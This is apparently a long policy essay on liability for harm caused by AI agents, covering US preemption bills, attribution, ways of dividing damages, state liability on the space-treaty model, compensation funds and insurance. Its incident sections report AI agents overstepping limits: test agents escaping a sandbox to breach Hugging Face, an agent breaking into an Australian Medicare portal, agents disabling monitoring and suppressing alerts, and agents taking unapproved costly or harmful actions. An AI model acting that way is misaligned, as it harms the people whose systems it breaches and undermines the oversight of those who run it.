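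The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft of June 2026, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents this as making leading state requirements national.

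The quoted phrase would probably cover the ARCH Act, which imposes liability specifically for developing, training and releasing frontier models. It might also cover SB 3444's shield for the same reason. AB 316 is more likely to survive, because it governs arguments in court and applies to users as well as developers. Ordinary negligence law isn't specific to AI, so the patient could probably still sue.

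Other federal drafts would leave states more power to regulate. The AI LEAD Act would displace only state laws that conflict with it and would let states add stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and pre-empt certain state rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that this draft also allows states to adopt stronger protections.

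The Senate duty-of-care draft would also override state AI laws, but the scope of that override is unknown. If it covered only special rules for AI developers, the patient would keep a negligence claim and might gain a federal standard to cite as evidence. If it also covered state tort claims, and only the government could enforce the new duty, a developer could break federal law without being liable to the patient.

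## Tracing harm by AI agents to a responsible company

Even under the strictest of these bills, a victim must prove that the defendant's AI system caused the harm. The clinic patient would have to find out which system cancelled the appointment, whose model it ran on, and who configured and instructed it. The defendant could then argue that someone's misuse of the system was the real cause. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be even to identify the system responsible.

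### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Agents running on both models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them with the test. OpenAI sells one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. The other was a research model that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model drove most of the attack.

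California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's later report. The agents were active for about four and a half days, and inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half. They gained access to five customer datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

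| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11–13 | The agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems until the company cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
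| 20 | The two companies compare their findings and connect the incidents |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reconstructed the timeline. But the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the log because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company used a downloadable model on its own computers instead.

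Stolen credentials linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without any help. Other traces would first have led an investigator who obtained the account records to two innocent customers. One owned the outside account, whose credentials had leaked, and the other ran an application on a cloud service through which the agents sent some of their traffic.

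The quick identification therefore owed a lot to OpenAI, which searched its own systems and contacted the victim. Liability can discourage companies from doing this. If an incident would cost a company $100 million in damages and victims have a one-in-four chance of tracing it without help, staying silent saves the company $75 million on average. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed $300 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice. The problem is worse under strict liability than under fault liability because even a careful company has to pay once it comes forward.

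### Disclosure and the state investigations

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed account of the attack and OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

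State attorneys general were less forgiving. At the start of August, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California served a subpoena on 30 September. Delaware had served one by early November, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

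California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

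OpenAI's own report gives California considerable support on foreseeability. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. In early July, they shut down a piece of internal software after finding that agents had taken it over. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI maintains that its own alert came first. This dispute bears on how careless OpenAI's monitoring was, but not on whether its agents caused the harm.

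The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants restitution and a penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, but counting misled customers could make the total much larger. Restitution returns what a defendant wrongly obtained, so it would not reimburse Hugging Face for its investigation and repairs.

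### Instructions and misuse

Once OpenAI had come forward, the remaining questions about cause were easy to answer. OpenAI had trained both models, run them on its own systems, removed the safeguards and set the task. Other people's mistakes also contributed, as Hugging Face users had left credentials in public, and both a supplier's software and Hugging Face's own systems had unknown flaws. A court might make some of these parties share the cost or reduce Hugging Face's damages. But OpenAI could not blame a human attacker, because nobody had deliberately turned the agents against Hugging Face.

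In ordinary commercial use, different companies usually train, configure and instruct an agent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) suggests that courts use the log of exchanges between user and agent to find where the agent departed from the task its user authorised. In Yao's example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the goal, but the agent chose the means without asking him to approve them.

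Yao would treat such a case much as courts treat independent contractors, where liability depends on who controlled how the work was done. Under that approach, Andrew's log would help the clinic patient's case against the companies behind the agent, because it shows he asked only to move up a list. If the log showed that he had approved the cancellation, he would be the more obvious defendant. If the agent had drifted from any task he could have endorsed, Yao would compare it to an employee who leaves work on a private errand, and would look to product liability.

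A developer's argument that somebody else caused the harm is strongest when a user deliberately misused the agent. The argument is much weaker when the user gave a vague instruction. In another of Yao's cases, an operator let a coding agent publish blog posts without review, and the agent wrote a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The operator was careless at most, so the developer could hardly call the post a crime that the operator committed with the developer's tool.

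The defendant usually holds the logs, and an agent may be able to interfere with them, which weakens them as evidence. OpenAI reported this autumn that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A log is much better evidence if a separate system keeps it where the agent cannot change it.

### Agents that copy, split and combine

Even with good logs, investigators may not know which agent to look for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the copy of Claude that approved the plan.

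The name in the log is weak evidence of who is responsible, because any agent can call itself Claude. Even if the agent is a genuine copy of Claude, that does not show who instructed it. Arbel and colleagues add that people have a reason to keep their agents anonymous even when they mean no harm, since anyone who can be traced can be sued. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

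They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human who may be held responsible for it, from "thick" identity, which groups AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the unit itself. They want thick identity because an owner cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does, just as an employer cannot prevent every crime by its staff. A victim seeking compensation mainly needs thin identity, because it leads to somebody who can pay.

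Arbel and colleagues propose to supply both through the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold property and be sued in its own name, and a digital certificate would mark each of its official acts. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and changes of ownership would go on a public record, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

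The certificate would work well for contracts and loans, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one. It would help the clinic patient much less, because an agent breaking into a booking system has no reason to present a certificate. Another part of the proposal would be more useful to victims of break-ins: A-corps would own the computing power their agents use, so an investigator who found the computers could then find the owner.

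A simpler scheme could combine three kinds of record. Each agent's requests would carry an identifier that the clinic could report. A registry would link that identifier to a company with an address and, ideally, insurance. The company's logs would then show what the agent did and on whose instructions.

A satellite's origin is easy to establish partly because states register satellites, but also because radar and telescopes can track them without the owner's cooperation and because satellites cannot copy themselves. AI agents have no equivalent of radar. The nearest substitute is the billing records of companies that rent out computing power, since every agent has to run somewhere. These records would miss small models on home computers, and they could mislead investigators when an agent uses a stolen account, as happened in July.

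### Three ways to divide the cost

If the patient can identify several companies that contributed to the injury, a court has to decide how much each one owes. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full damages from any of them. A court can instead limit each company's liability to a share that reflects its causal contribution, but then the patient loses any share that a company cannot pay.

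Market-share liability lets victims recover damages when they know what kind of product injured them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs could not identify the manufacturer of the DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, that their mothers had taken. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless that manufacturer proved it could not have made the pills.

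Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share too. How much this helps a victim depends on which of the three rules applies.

### Open-weight models that somebody has altered

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model, making it open-weight, and a small company removes the model's safeguards. A deployer builds a booking agent on the modified model, and the agent causes the patient's $10 million injury. A court assigns 20 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 50 per cent to the small company and 30 per cent to the deployer. The developer can pay any sum, but the small company has only $100,000 and the deployer $1 million.

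If liability is divided by causal contribution, the patient collects $2 million from the developer and everything the other two have, for a total of $3.1 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $10 million, and the developer still pays $8.9 million even if it recovers everything the others own.

That is harsh on the developer, which could do nothing about the model after publishing it, but the developer chose to publish and the patient had no say. A sensible compromise would make the developer jointly liable for harm from changes it should have expected, such as the removal of safeguards, and liable only for its own share when somebody retrained the model for a very different purpose. The ARCH Act comes close to the first rule, since it covers foreseeable harm from modified versions of published models.

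Market-share liability has no role if everyone knows which model the agent used, because it would only make other developers pay for harm caused by a model they did not build.

### Several models acting together

Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while companies increasingly use systems in which one agent delegates parts of a task to specialised agents from other companies. Suppose one company's agent finds the flaw in the clinic's software, a second company's agent writes the code to exploit it, and a third's runs the code. The patient would not have been hurt if any one of the agents had refused.

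This injury is hard to divide by causal contribution because each agent was necessary for all of it. A court would have to compare how careless the companies were or split the cost equally. The Space Liability Convention uses both methods to share the cost of damage from falling collision debris between launching States, while letting the victim collect in full from either. The same approach would suit AI agents, and it would give each company a reason to keep logs and to stop its agents from working with unidentified or uninsured ones.

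The case is different if only one of two agents caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and one of them hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. That was fair because both had been careless. But under strict liability, a company might have to pay for an injury that it did not cause and could not have prevented, so it should at least be able to avoid liability with reliable logs showing that its agent was not the cause. Market share would be a poor basis for dividing liability, because a company's sales have little to do with what its agent did in one accident.

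### Small losses to many people

Suppose agents from several companies improperly charge a million people $20 each. The total is $20 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer or trace an agent for $20, and joint and several liability doesn't help if nobody sues. The victims would need a class action or a suit by a state attorney general on the public's behalf.

Once somebody brings a case, dividing the cost among the companies is easier than it would be after a single accident. Payment records might connect most of the charges to particular companies, and each company could pay for its own. Without those records, market-share liability produces roughly the right total but may divide that total inaccurately. A company with 60 per cent of the market would pay $12 million of a $20 million total. If its competitor's agents were three times as likely to make improper charges, the larger company would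 have caused only a third of the harm, or about $6.7 million.

Market-share liability also weakens each company's reason to take care. A company that pays 40 per cent of all losses saves only 40 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents, and its competitors save the rest. A court could reduce this problem by adjusting each company's share for how often its agents misbehave in independent tests.

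### Attackers who hide which model they used

A victim may be able to show that an AI agent carried out an attack but not which agent it was. Hugging Face was in this position on 16 July. If a criminal was behind the attack, the criminal is the obvious defendant but may be impossible to find. Joint and several liability would let the victim recover all its damages from any developer whose model could have carried out the attack. If five models were equally likely to have been used, a developer could have to pay all the damages despite an 80 per cent chance that its model was not involved. Liability cannot be divided by causal contribution when nobody knows who contributed.

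Market-share liability is the only one of the three designed for this problem, but AI models are much less alike than DES pills. A developer with strong safeguards and the largest market share would pay the most for other companies' weaker precautions, even though its own model is less likely to have helped the attacker.

The exception for defendants who can prove their innocence would correct part of this. A developer that runs its model on its own computers could search its logs and show that the attack did not come from those computers. The developer of an open-weight model could not, because it has no records of what people do with their copies. Market-share liability would therefore remove the legal advantage that a developer can otherwise gain by publishing weights.

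Dividing liability by market share might also make publishing weights too expensive for developers whose models are mostly harmless, so a court should count only models capable of the attack when it calculates the shares. Even then, the victim could collect only from developers within the court's reach. If developers with 40 per cent of the market are abroad and ignore the judgment, the victim recovers at most 60 per cent of the loss.

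## Whether states could answer for their AI developers

Victims of AI harm can collect only from developers that a court can reach, and many victims live far from the countries where the leading developers work. Space law avoids this problem because the victim's government can claim compensation from the launching State without suing a company. A treaty on the same model could make governments liable for harm caused by AI companies on their territory, a much heavier obligation than they have under present international law.

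### What states owe today

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has adopted three texts on when a state must answer for harm abroad. None is a treaty, but courts often treat the first as a statement of existing law.

That first text, the 2001 articles on state responsibility, requires a state to make full reparation for any breach of an international obligation that is attributable to it. A private company's conduct is attributed to a state only in a few situations, for example if the state controlled the company, gave it governmental powers, or later adopted the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for attribution in 1986, when it held that American funding, training and equipment for rebels in Nicaragua did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. Merely allowing a company to train a model falls far short of that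 standard.

A state can still breach its own duty of due diligence if it fails to restrain people on its territory. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had warned nobody. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage in Washington State caused by fumes from a Canadian smelter. The smelter was a lawful private business that harmed people across a border, as an AI developer might, but Canada had agreed to the arbitration in advance.

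The Commission's 2001 articles on prevention set out specific steps for due diligence. A state should require authorisation for hazardous activities, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, consult countries that might be harmed, and warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles cover a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of lesser harm, so they could cover an AI agent with a 1-in-200 chance of doing $10 billion of damage. But they apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. An agent that shut down a foreign power grid might be covered, while one that copied a database probably would not.

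Due diligence is also a form of fault liability, so a state that supervised its developers reasonably owes nothing, however large the disaster. Nobody has settled what reasonable supervision of a frontier AI developer involves.

In 2006 the Commission turned to losses that happen even though the state took care. Its principles on the allocation of loss recommend that states make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should make sure that more is available. The principles count the cost of reasonable response measures as damage, which would help the victim of a break-in, but they are only recommendations and cover only the same physically hazardous activities.

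In *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities*, Wedenig (2025) questions the Commission's decision to separate liability for lawful but harmful activities from responsibility for wrongful ones. In practice, the separation disadvantages victims of AI, because the rules that bind states require a breach and the principles that cover harm without a breach are not binding.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when the harm could be irreversible. They consider the principle part of general international law, which would bind even states that have signed no treaty on AI. Human rights law adds a duty to protect life, including from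 threats the state did not create. On this argument, the duty to regulate applies if the risk of extinction is more than negligible, even if extinction is unlikely.

The first step is the weakest, because Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope. The principle is also vague about how much a state must do, so a government that required developers to publish safety reports could say it had complied. If the argument is right, it would help a victim's government most against a state with no rules at all, but it would not make a state pay for a disaster that happened despite good regulation.

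### An American agent in an Australian health portal

An incident in 2026 showed how little these rules offer a government harmed by another country's AI agent. In June, OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

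The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It did so without an account or password, by sending instructions through the public reporting page that the server then carried out. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in.

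OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that this was 84 days after the break-in. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office heard of it only nine days after the email arrived. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the company told the government about the breach.

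Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI's agents had breached at least four Australian government websites, including the portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded.

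The government ordered its own agencies to conduct a rapid review. In its *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called OpenAI's later cooperation constructive but found the timing and method of its first disclosure inadequate. The department thought the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

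On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a new offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

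Such an offence would fill a gap that the lawyer Blaine Hattie describes in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Australia already criminalises unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor would have to attribute intention or knowledge to the company, which is very hard if nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did.

All these measures target companies and future incidents. By early December 2026, Australia had not announced a claim for compensation against OpenAI or the United States. A claim against the United States would be weak under present law. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion, so Australia would have to show that Washington had failed to exercise due diligence. It would also have to persuade a tribunal that the duty covers an intrusion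 that broke nothing.

### The same breach under a copy of the space treaty

Suppose instead that Australia and the United States had joined a treaty identical to the Space Liability Convention, except that it applied to AI systems rather than space objects.

Australia could claim in its own name, without first going to an American court, because the portal belonged to a government agency. If the agent had broken into a private clinic, the clinic would need a government to take up its case.

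**Liable state.** The United States would be liable because an American company was running its own model in its own test, even though no American official had ordered the intrusion or known about it. Liability without official involvement is the treaty's biggest advantage over present law. If the computers were in another country, that country might be liable as well.

The Convention requires proof of fault for damage to another spacecraft but not for damage on the ground. A statistics portal is more like a farmer under a falling satellite than like another satellite, since it exposes nobody else to danger. The United States could argue that Australia should still have to prove fault, because anyone who connects a server to the internet joins a risky shared environment, much as a satellite operator does. Australia might be able to prove it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University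 of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But an agent that looks up public statistics may need some access, so a Claims Commission would probably ask how OpenAI had limited and monitored that access.

**Damage.** This requirement is a serious problem for the claim. The Convention covers death, injury, impaired health, and loss of or damage to property. The agent copied information that Australia still has and left behind one small file. Australia's best argument would be the one Canada made about Cosmos 954, that property is damaged when its owner cannot safely use it until somebody has searched it. A server that a stranger has been able to control is in a similar condition. But fragments of the Soviet reactor could kill, whereas OpenAI described in its email what the agent had touched and said it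 had found no lasting access. Australia had good reason to check that account itself, and most of its loss was the cost of checking.

Nobody could tell Stone how much staff time the response had taken, whether the agency had paid for outside help or what other work had been delayed, but Canada accounted for its search to the cent. If Australia, like Canada, claimed only its extra costs, it could not charge for the ordinary shifts of analysts at Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre. It should not recover the cost of repairing the flaw either, because the flaw existed before the agent found it. The cost of the rapid review would probably be excluded too, because the review was meant to prepare for later incidents.

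Canada recovered about 21 per cent of what its own agencies had spent. If the Australian response cost A$2 million (an invented figure), the same share would be about A$430,000, and few governments would start a dispute with an ally over that amount.

**Defence.** The United States could reduce the award only by proving gross negligence or intentional harm on Australia's side. It would point out that the portal let strangers run commands without a password. Failing to notice such a flaw is probably not gross negligence, but if staff had known about it and ignored it for a year, that might be. The agency was slow to read OpenAI's email, but this would not help the United States, because the break-in had happened twelve weeks earlier. Disputes about this defence would be much more common for AI than for satellites, since most break-ins exploit a weakness in the victim's system.

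Australia would have a year from learning of the damage, until about 10 September 2027, to present its claim. The United States could reply that a diligent agency would have spotted the intrusion in its own logs in June 2026, which would bring the deadline forward by almost three months. A Claims Commission's awards are not normally binding, and the Commission would have trouble establishing the facts. Stone stresses that AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did, and the Convention gives a Commission no power to make a private company hand over its logs.

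An AI treaty would therefore need its own definition of damage. It could include the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, as American hacking law already does in private suits. The treaty would also need to set a minimum loss for claims. Even a failed break-in makes work for a security team, so without a minimum, every failed attempt by an AI agent could support a claim between states, and foreign ministries would have more claims than they could handle.

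### What would replace the launch

An AI model has no single equivalent of a rocket launch, which happens once and in one place. The stages that might replace it can happen in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the deploying company may be liable under local law, but it is unclear whether the American developer is.

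To see which governments would pay, suppose the developer trained the model on rented computers in Norway, a Malaysian company runs the chatbot on computers in Singapore, and an Indonesian in Jakarta follows its bad advice.

| Event that makes a state liable | States liable in the example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | United States, Norway | These states can supervise before the model exists | Companies can train in a country outside the treaty |
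| Release | United States | The developer chooses to expose the public to the model | Misses harm during internal tests, such as the Medicare breach |
| Hosting | Singapore | The host can cut off the system and may hold records | Misses models on home computers, and the host may know little about the model |
| Use | Malaysia, Indonesia | These states are closest to the accident | Often includes the victim's own state |

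The Convention makes a state liable if it meets any one of four descriptions. An AI treaty with the same rule would make all five of these states liable. If it also copied the Convention's exclusion of a liable state's own nationals, the Indonesian could get nothing. For a product that people use in a hundred countries, such a broad definition of a liable state would exclude most of the victims.

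Training is the best of the four, provided that the treaty also makes the state from which a developer runs its own models liable, including for accidents during tests. A developer could still move its training to a country outside the treaty, so the state where it has its headquarters should remain liable wherever the computers are.

Norway would also owe unlimited damages for a model its officials had never examined, merely because a foreign company had rented computers there. The Convention makes a country that provides a launch site liable in the same way, but that country can at least see the rocket. A small state would either refuse large data centres or insist on knowing what its tenants were training. Such disclosure might be useful, but it would be fairer to make the host state pay only if the developer's home state did not.

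A rule based on training would put most of the cost on the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. The rule is practical because only a few governments would have to supervise developers. But the treaty would achieve little unless those two countries joined, and they have the strongest reasons to stay out.

### Victims in the developer's own country

A satellite is about as likely to pass over people in one country as in another of the same size. But AI companies often have many customers at home, so the Convention's exclusion of a launching State's nationals would matter more for AI. Hugging Face is an American company, so it would have no claim under the treaty for the July intrusion, even though that attack did far more damage than the one on the Medicare portal. If the clinic patient from the earlier example were Australian and an American company's agent had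 cancelled the appointment, Australia could claim without proving fault, while a patient in Ohio with the same injury would have to rely on American tort law.

The American patient would then have a weaker claim than a foreigner whose compensation came partly from American taxes. Legislators could correct this by giving their own citizens the same right to compensation. The Commission's 2006 principles already contain the reverse protection, that foreign victims should have remedies at least as good as those of domestic victims of the same accident. A treaty could require both, although governments usually resist treaties that regulate how they compensate their own people.

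### Whether a government would pay for a catastrophe

A government can tax and borrow, so it can pay sums that would bankrupt any company. In the earlier example, a developer had $5 billion and its agent did $10 billion of damage, so the victims could recover only half their losses. A large state could pay the full $10 billion.

A state that could pay the claim might not. If it bargained the claim down to half, as the Soviet Union did with Canada, the victims would receive $5 billion. The developer could have paid that much itself, so they would gain only if the state paid in addition to the company. A catastrophe large enough to hurt many countries would probably also hurt the liable state, whose voters would then have to compensate foreigners while rebuilding their own cities. If the state refused to pay, nobody could easily seize its assets.

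A promise of unlimited compensation is therefore worth less than it appears. Victims might collect more under a treaty that caps compensation but makes awards binding and requires money to be set aside in advance.

### Supervision, rivalry and denial

The stronger argument for state liability is that it gives governments a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose all $10 billion of the damage would fall on foreigners. The developer's government can expect to pay $200 million if the developer spends nothing on safety, but only $50 million if the developer spends $70 million. The government would therefore save $150 million on average by making the company take care. Unlike a foreign victim, it can also inspect the laboratory, set licence conditions and demand the logs.

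Making states liable for harms caused by their AI developers works only if governments supervise those developers. If a government simply paid the damages, the developer would bear none of the loss and would have no financial reason to spend on safety, an extreme case of moral hazard. The government would have to require precautions by law or recover the money from the developer, as many spacefaring states do through licences and insurance.

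Recovering the money from the company would also answer most of the objection that taxpayers should not bear a private company's risk. Tran notes that governments can justify paying for vaccine injuries because vaccination benefits everybody, and that this reasoning is harder to apply to commercial AI. The objection remains for losses beyond what the company can pay. The best reply is that the government chose to allow the activity and taxes its profits, while people abroad had no say in that choice.

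Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. Tran describes an AI arms race that is increasingly replacing international cooperation. A government that believes it is in a race will hesitate to accept liability that grows with its companies' activity. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the Space Liability Convention despite their rivalry, but they expected accidents to be rare. In 2026, one company's AI agents breached at least four government websites in one foreign country, so a government that signed an AI treaty could expect claims almost immediately.

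A state could also deny responsibility for an AI agent much more easily than the Soviet Union could for Cosmos 954, because the government best placed to identify the agent may be the one that would have to pay. Confirming the agent's origin could also reveal what a secret model can do.

Absolute liability could make it somewhat easier for a state to admit that an AI agent was its own, because the state can pay without conceding that it did anything wrong. This could help in a crisis. According to the Lowy Institute article, governments may mistake an accident by an AI agent for a deliberate attack, and might have only minutes to decide how to respond. If a treaty gave states a routine way to say that an agent was theirs and that they would pay for the damage, fewer accidents might escalate. A state could abuse this procedure by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the treaty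 would have to leave the law on deliberate attacks unchanged.

Even a good treaty of this kind would leave victims dependent on their own government. The Straits Times reports that Australia and the United States already disagree over Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news. An Australian government might drop a hospital's claim in exchange for a concession on either issue, and the hospital could not stop it. Australia's plan to regulate developers directly avoids this weakness, since it needs no agreement from the United States and applies to any company that wants to do business in Australia. But it does less for the victim, because penalties normally go to the state.

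### An international compensation fund

A fund could pay victims without waiting for one government to accept liability towards another. Tran examines cross-border compensation for other harms, including vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. Tran draws several principles that an AI scheme might use, including strict liability, channelling and collective funds, but does not design an institution because the political barriers are so high.

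Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly somebody must respond. Private insurers can usually handle losses with identifiable victims and a measurable cost, and break-ins like the one in Australia mostly fall into this category. When losses are as large as those from a nuclear accident, a state often has to act as the insurer of last resort. Financial crises and attacks on critical infrastructure are harder to handle, because governments improvise and put their own interests first. Slow, diffuse harm is harder still, because no single event forces anyone to act. A compensation fund would therefore suit large accidents with identifiable victims better than the gradual effects of AI on a country's culture.

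The compensation system for oil spills is a useful precedent. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. If the damage exceeds that limit, an international fund pays the rest, up to a total of 203 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund accounting unit), or a little under $300 million. The fund's money comes from companies in member states that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. An optional supplementary fund raises the ceiling for the states that join it.

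The fund charges the companies that receive the oil rather than the countries where the ships are registered, which is its most useful feature for AI. An AI fund could similarly charge companies for the frontier AI services they sell in member countries. Australia and the European Union could start one even if the United States and China stayed out. It would raise nothing from open-weight models that people download for free, unless it also charged the companies that rent out computing power.

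To claim from such a fund, victims would only have to show that an AI agent had harmed them, not which company's agent it was. The fund could have started paying Hugging Face before anyone knew whose model was behind the attack, and reclaimed the money once OpenAI came forward. It would also help people in countries where few companies carry insurance and courts are slow, whom Tran expects private insurance to serve badly.

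If the fund charged developers based only on their sales, it would weaken deterrence just as market-share liability does. It could reduce this problem by charging more to developers with bad safety records and by recovering its payments from any developer it identified as responsible for the harm.

The oil fund's ceiling would cover less than 3 per cent of a $10 billion accident. If developers released 20 agents a year and each had a 1-in-200 chance of causing an accident that large, there would be one every ten years on average. A fund that covered them in full would need to collect about $1 billion a year. But the first accident might come in the second year, when the fund held at most $2 billion. The remaining $8 billion or more would have to come from insurers, governments, or loans repaid from future contributions.

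## What private insurers will cover and how they affect safety

Insurers could cover part of the cost of a large AI accident, but so far they have agreed to cover very little. In mid-2026, the largest AI-specific policies paid up to $50 million, or 0.5% of the $10 billion accident in the earlier example. Insurance gives insurers a reason to make their customers safer, since they would have to pay for an accident, but it also gives customers less reason to take care.

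### How a liability policy works

Suppose a small software company built the agent that injured the clinic patient, and a court orders the company to pay $10 million. The company pays an insurer an annual premium of $50,000 for a policy that covers what it owes to people it harms. It pays the first $100,000 of the damages itself, which is the deductible. The insurer then pays up to the policy's limit, here $5 million, and the patient has to seek the remaining $4.9 million from the company's own assets. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover. If this policy excluded injuries caused by AI, the insurer would pay nothing.

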